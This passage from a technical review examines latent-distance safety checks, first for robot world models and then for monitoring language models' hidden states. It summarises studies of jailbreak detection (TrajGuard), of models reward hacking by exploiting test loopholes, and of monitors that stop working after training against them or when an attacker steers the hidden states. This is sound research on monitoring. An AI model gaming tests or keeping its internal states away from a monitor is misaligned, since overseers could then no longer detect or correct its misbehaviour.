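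The false-alarm rates here are averages over ten datasets, at a threshold that catches 95% of images from other domains. Using the distance to the nearest training images in a fine-tuned network's features, the rate was 25.8%. The Mahalanobis distance reduced it to 16.2%. Keeping the nearest-neighbour distance but first screening images with a general-purpose network's features reduced it to 2.5%. Better features helped much more than a better distance. The Mahalanobis result also shows that the fine-tuned features still contained useful information that the nearest-neighbour distance did not capture, so poor detection does not prove that the features lack the information.

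For robots, Mootz and colleagues measure the loss as overlap. They divide the latent states and actions into cells and calculate the percentage of recorded safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions do, the overlap is 20%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then refuse at least those 200 safe actions to block every recorded unsafe one.

A visual navigation experiment compared three ways of using safety labels: to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, to train the world model itself, or to train a separate encoder. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With the same conformal limit on missed hazards, its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

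### Encoding only the most likely state

A program can also lose information about the hazard before encoding if it passes on only the most likely state. Suppose one belief gives a 5% probability to an overheated pan and another gives 45%. The most likely state is a safe pan in both cases, so the distance between the encoded states is zero. If the encoder can distinguish a safe pan from an overheated one, $W_1$ between the full beliefs is 0.4 times the latent distance between those two states.

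Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, encode a whole set of possible states instead. In their simulation, a drone must carry a load on a 0.8-metre rod through a gate 1.2 metres wide. The drone's estimated state has 16 numbers, each of which may be wrong by up to 0.02 or 0.05, depending on the quantity. These error ranges form a box of possible states, which the program passes through the encoder layer by layer. Where a layer bends the box, the program encloses the result in a slightly larger, simpler shape that still contains every possible latent state.

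The final shape is a zonotope, which consists of a centre $c$ and vectors $g_j$ that the program can add with any weights between −1 and 1. For a linear safety score $h(z)=w^\top z+b$, which is negative when the drone is unsafe, the worst value in the set is

$$h_{\min}=w^\top c+b-\sum_j |w^\top g_j|$$

For vertical clearance, the sum averaged 0.070. With a sum of that size, a set with a score of 0.05 at its centre would have a worst score of −0.02, even though the centre score looks safe.

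The controller that used the worst score passed through the gate in all five test scenarios. A controller that used only the centre succeeded in one scenario, and another that subtracted a fixed margin of 0.031 succeeded in two. This margin was less than half of what vertical clearance needed on average, and about five times what the score for the load's swinging needed.

The set-based check was only slightly more conservative than checking the centre alone, rating 44.4% of 3,324 evaluations as safe compared with 48.5%. The difference was 135 evaluations in which the centre looked safe but some state in the set did not. In one scenario, the last of these warnings came 0.8 seconds before the centre-based controller hit the gate. These cases were not necessarily dangerous, because the true state may have been safe and the enclosing shape may have included impossible states.

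The method does not recover a hazard that the representation leaves out. If the encoder ignores temperature, adding hotter pans to the set does not reveal the danger. The evidence is also limited to five simulated scenarios and uses physical measurements rather than camera images. The latent model's errors were too large for the paper's theorem to guarantee safety.

### Checks before trusting a latent distance

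The most direct check is to stage the hazard. A builder can overheat a pan under supervision and compare the latent distance between hot and cool runs with the usual distance between cool runs. If the two are similar, the builder cannot use the distance to detect overheating. If the hot runs are clearly farther away, the builder still has to rule out other causes, such as different lighting on the day of the test.

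*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and Tao, 2024) proposes a check for missing information that does not require knowing what is hidden. It compares two estimates of future reward from the same internal state. One adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next state, which assumes that the state contains everything relevant from the past. The other uses the rewards that actually followed. A difference beyond estimation error suggests that the state is missing information. To look for a hazard that does not affect the reward, a builder would have to use a safety cost instead of the reward.

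| Check | What it needs | What a good result cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Staged hazard | Safe and unsafe recordings that are otherwise alike | That the distance responds to other hazards |
| Mutual information | Images with safety labels | That rare failures are visible, or that the model can foresee them |
| Open-loop rollouts | Recorded actions and outcomes | That predictions hold for actions missing from the recordings |
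| Overlap | Labelled actions and a choice of cell size | That safe and unsafe cases are separate, since very small cells always give zero |
| Lambda discrepancy | Recorded rewards or safety costs | That the state contains information irrelevant to those rewards or costs |
| World-model prediction error | New observations during operation | That the latent state includes the hazard |

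## Can these distances monitor large language models?

Large language models also compute internal states, so an engineer could record these states during harmless use and check whether later states differ from them. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token. These vectors, called hidden states, serve as the latent state. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers with 768 numbers per vector, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 12,000 vectors. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, each vector has 2,880 numbers.

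### How the setting differs

A language model receives its text exactly, unlike a robot with a dirty camera, so its uncertainty comes mostly from ambiguous context. A question about opening locks could come from a locksmith or a burglar, and a better sensor would not reveal which. The model also has no explicit belief with a mean and a variance. For a given text, each layer computes a single vector per token, so getting a distribution requires pooling the vectors of many tokens. The spread of that distribution reflects how varied the text is rather than how uncertain the model is.

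The sampling problem described earlier is much worse in high dimensions. In 2,880 dimensions, using 100 tokens instead of one reduces the error of an estimated $W_1$ by only about 0.2%, unless the hidden states lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions.

There is also no agreed ground metric. An engineer has to choose both a layer and a distance, and Euclidean distance may change more when the topic changes than when the model goes from honesty to deception. Harmless shifts, already a problem for robot monitors, are routine for a general-purpose model, which may answer questions about French grammar, tax law and cooking within a minute.

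### Correct and incorrect reasoning

The most direct use of $W_1$ on hidden states is on mathematics problems. In *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each of 500 problems eight times. They kept the 84% of problems with both correct and incorrect attempts. They then slid a 100-token window along each attempt in steps of 25 tokens. At each position, they computed the $W_1$ distance from the window's last-layer hidden states to those of each window in the attempts with the opposite outcome, and kept the smallest value. A window therefore gets a large distance only if it is far from every window in those attempts.

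A separate measure of reasoning quality was how often the model reached the right answer when it finished the solution 16 times from each position. As attempts went on, this success rate fell and the distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between the two average curves. Any two curves that change steadily along the text would correlate strongly, so comparing changes from one position to the next is more informative. Where the success rate changed, its change had a correlation of −0.42 with the change in distance. The true relation may be stronger, because 16 completions give a noisy estimate. For a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, and the analysis counted changes as small as 6.25 points.

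Chen and colleagues also prove when the distance should rise after an error. They assume that a correct and an incorrect attempt draw their hidden states from the same distributions up to some token and from different ones afterwards. Let $D$ be the true $W_1$ distance between two spans after that token, and let $\eta$ bound the average sampling error. The expected measured distance is at most $\eta$ before the error and at least $D-\eta$ after it, so it is certain to rise if $D>2\eta$. For spans of $n$ tokens and hidden states of length at most $M$, the bound is

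$$\eta=2\,C\,M\,n^{-1/d}$$

where $C$ is a constant. With 100 tokens and thousands of dimensions, $n^{-1/d}$ is almost 1. $D$ cannot exceed $2M$, so the condition requires $C$ to be below about ½. If the hidden states pointed in independent random directions, $C$ would be about 1.4 and the theorem could never apply. It needs hidden states with much simpler structure.

As evidence that the condition holds, the paper reports that correct and incorrect spans become easier to separate at larger distances. The area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rises from about 0.65 to above 0.97. However, this AUC appears to use the success rate as the score, within groups of spans at similar distances, so it does not measure how accurately the distance detects errors. The average distance rose only from about 0.67 in the first quarter of positions to 0.75 in the last.

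The distance was meant for use in training. Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, and the new method, SHEAR, multiplies that credit or blame by the distance. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint of each run. The last column shows results from training with a separate model that scores individual steps.

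| Model | Standard training | SHEAR | Better of two step-scoring methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.7% | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4% | 46.9% | 41.2% |

On programming tasks, the gains were 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. As with image encoders, replacing $W_1$ with another distance that compares whole distributions made little difference, whether that was MMD or the Chamfer distance, which matches each hidden state to the nearest one in the other set. Using the angle between the spans' average hidden states gave worse results, 48.4% compared with 48.8% for standard training. That gap is no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so it is only weak evidence that comparing average directions hurts performance.

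All of this concerns correctness rather than safety. The method also could not serve as a live monitor in its present form, because choosing the opposing group requires knowing whether the attempt being scored ended in a right answer.

### Distance from harmless prompts

TrajGuard comes closer to a safety monitor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, look for signs that someone has tricked a model into giving a harmful answer. They fit one Gaussian to the hidden states of 8,000 harmless prompts and another to those of 10,000 harmful ones, after projecting the states to fewer dimensions. As the model writes its answer, the program scores each new state $z$ by the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances:

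$$r(z)=d_B(z)^2-d_M(z)^2$$

Here $d_B$ is the distance to the harmless (benign) Gaussian, with mean $\mu_B$, and $d_M$ is the distance to the harmful (malicious) one, with mean $\mu_M$. The program averages the score over eight tokens and eight layers, smooths it over time, and raises an alarm when it stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. The language model then pauses and judges the text written so far. If it classifies the text as "safe", the score resets and the model continues writing.

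TrajGuard's score is a classifier built from two distances, one to harmless states and one to harmful states, so it cannot detect unfamiliar states that lie on the far side of the harmless ones. Suppose that on one coordinate harmless states have mean 0, harmful states have mean 4, and both have standard deviation 1. Then $r=z^2-(z-4)^2=8z-16$, a straight line that crosses zero halfway between the means. A state at −10 is ten standard deviations from the harmless mean, but its score is −96, which counts as very safe. The squared distance from the harmless mean alone would be 100 and would raise an alarm.

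Liu and colleagues tested 12 types of attack on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, 65% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and 5% succeeded with TrajGuard, compared with 8% for the best competing defence, a separate model that screens prompts. The paper reports a 95% defence rate for TrajGuard, which includes the third or so of attacks that failed even without a defence. TrajGuard prevented about 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

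The false-alarm rate rose by 1.5 percentage points on 250 safe questions about sensitive subjects and did not rise on 200 ordinary instructions. A test on one of the models shows that these figures depend on the language model's second opinion.

| Version | Increase in false alarms | Added time per response |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 18.4 points | 0.8 ms |
| Language model judges every 40 tokens | 1.0 points | 750.2 ms |
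| Distance first, then judgment | 1.0 points | 189.9 ms |

Judging at regular intervals produced no more false alarms than the full system, so the distance contributed speed here, because it was used to determine when to run the slower check. The results do not include the share of attacks that each version stopped.

Liu and colleagues expect that specialised fields such as medicine or law would need new reference data. They also note that an attacker with full access to the model and the monitor might be able to keep the hidden states out of the harmful region.

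### Changes in the next word

A language model outputs an explicit probability distribution over the next token. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) defines a model's vulnerability as the largest KL divergence that a small disturbance of its input vectors can cause in this distribution without being detected by a monitor of the model's attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens. The smaller this divergence, the safer the model is considered to be. The monitor is based on rational inattention, an economic theory of how people make decisions when processing information takes effort.

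The paper compares outputs rather than hidden states, but one of its results connects the two. If the hidden state moves from $h$ to $h'$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\frac{L^2}{4\kappa^2}\,\|h-h'\|^2$$

where $L$ is the most that the scores of the possible next tokens can change per unit of hidden-state distance, and $\kappa$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, this limits the change in any next token's probability to $L\|h-h'\|/(2\sqrt2\,\kappa)$. For $L=\kappa=1$ and a movement of 0.1, the limit is 3.5 percentage points. It covers one token, and a response may have thousands.

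The experiment used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, a similar model from 2021. Both had to complete sentences with an ambiguous "it" by choosing an adjective such as "open" or "closed". GPT-2's predictions changed more than GPT-Neo's under disturbances that stayed close to or within the monitor's limit. This shows that the measure can distinguish two small models on one artificial task, but not that it predicts harm. Describing a restaurant as "closed" instead of "open" is not dangerous in itself, and a model that ignored its input would get a perfect score. The search for the worst disturbance can also miss it, which would make a model seem safer than it is.

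### A learned state with its own dynamics

Representational Effective Theory (RET) takes the approach of the world models described earlier. Instead of measuring distances between raw hidden states, it learns a smaller state that is easier to predict. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, use an encoder $f$ that turns the history of hidden states at one layer into a state $z_t$ with 128 numbers. A transition model $T$ predicts the next one, and training minimizes the average of

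$$\|T(z_t)-\bar f(h_{1:t+1})\|_1$$

where $\bar f$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. For monitoring, they add a second loss that trains the first of the 128 numbers to indicate reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task. In their experiment, a model writes programs, and loopholes in the test software let wrong programs pass.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether a monitor built before a model learns to cheat still works afterwards. The original model, GPT-OSS-20B, cheated in 5 of 1,995 responses. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, simple pattern checks flagged 970. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built the monitor without any of the later model's responses. Instead, they had a different language model write 1,035 example solutions, of which 534 used a loophole, 247 considered one and rejected it, and 254 never mentioned one. They ran these texts through the original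 model and trained the monitor on its hidden states.

They then applied the unchanged monitor to 553 responses from the later model. The AUC for single tokens was 0.995, but this excludes ambiguous passages, such as those where the model considers a loophole without deciding to use it. The monitor flagged every response that the pattern checks had labelled as cheating, along with 14 others. Ten of the 14 contained reasoning about cheating, including one that decided to use a loophole but ended before giving an answer.

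If about half of the responses were honest, 14 false alarms give a false alarm rate of roughly 5%, which is low for a model that cheats half the time. At the original model's cheating rate, however, 1,000 responses would contain two or three cases of cheating and about 50 false alarms, or about 14 if only the four unexplained alarms count as errors.

The monitor did better than a linear classifier and a score based on the difference between average hidden states, both trained on the same texts. But it is a classifier trained on labelled examples rather than a distance, and the test covered the same three loopholes as its training texts. In a version without labels, which is closer to this report's subject, the states moved on average toward clusters associated with cheating before the first token annotated as cheating. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this version as a monitor, and someone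 would still have to determine which clusters indicate cheating.

The monitor could also change the model's behaviour. On 64 problems, adjusting the hidden states whenever the score was high reduced cheating from 37.5% to zero. It kept all 12 honest solutions that had passed the tests, but more responses ended without an answer.

Training against the monitor was riskier. When the training loss directly penalized high monitor scores, the model's hidden states changed so much that after 720 steps the monitor no longer flagged known examples of cheating. Lowering the reward for flagged responses avoided most of this problem. A distance could fail in the same way, because a model could learn to keep its hidden states near the safe reference while misbehaving.

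### Trained probes

The classifiers that companies use on hidden states are mostly probes. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard version, which is logistic regression on one layer. From labelled examples, the program learns a vector $w$ and a number $b$, and estimates the probability of the bad behaviour from a hidden state $h$ as

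$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

If the two Gaussians in TrajGuard's score have the same covariance $\Sigma$, the quadratic terms cancel and the score becomes $2(\mu_M-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ plus a constant, which is a linear probe.

OpenAI already uses activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and people. The essay *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* says that the probes run on every token the model generates. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built similar systems, in which a probe that needs little compute determines when to call a language model. Those two systems look for misuse by people rather than misbehaviour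 by the model.

Research on misbehaviour also supports using probes. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that a linear probe on hidden states predicted unsafe final answers significantly better than any method that read the model's written reasoning, and could do so before the reasoning ended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time.

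### Bad examples or a stable reference

A probe needs examples of the behaviour it should detect. RET shows that invented examples can be enough, but someone has to think of the behaviour first. A distance can be used without such examples, even for failures nobody imagined, but its reference has to cover all harmless uses and stay valid when the model changes.

The second condition seems hard to meet for a simple geometric reason. Suppose an update adds the same vector $v$ to every hidden state without affecting behaviour. The $W_1$ distance from the old reference is then the length of $v$, whatever its direction. The change in a probe's score depends only on the component of $v$ along $w$. In 2,880 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and $w$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{2880}$, or 2%, so the update would barely change the probe's score. For the same reason, the probe would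 fail to detect a new kind of failure that moves the hidden states in some other direction.

Real updates are less uniform, and training that rewards evasion may move the hidden states specifically along $w$, as the direct penalty on RET's score did. The update in the RET experiment was also fairly small, since it trained only a compact set of added weights. A model trained from scratch would have entirely different hidden states and would need a new probe and a new reference.

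None of these studies uses the same failures to compare a probe with a distance based only on safe text. TrajGuard was not compared with a trained probe, and every monitor in the RET experiment used labelled examples. The closest evidence is from Shone and Dunlap (2026), who selected individual neurons to detect harmful text without training on labels (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the neurons were selected using descriptions of what each one responds to, the result shows that labels help detect a known type of harm, but not how well a distance would detect an unknown one.
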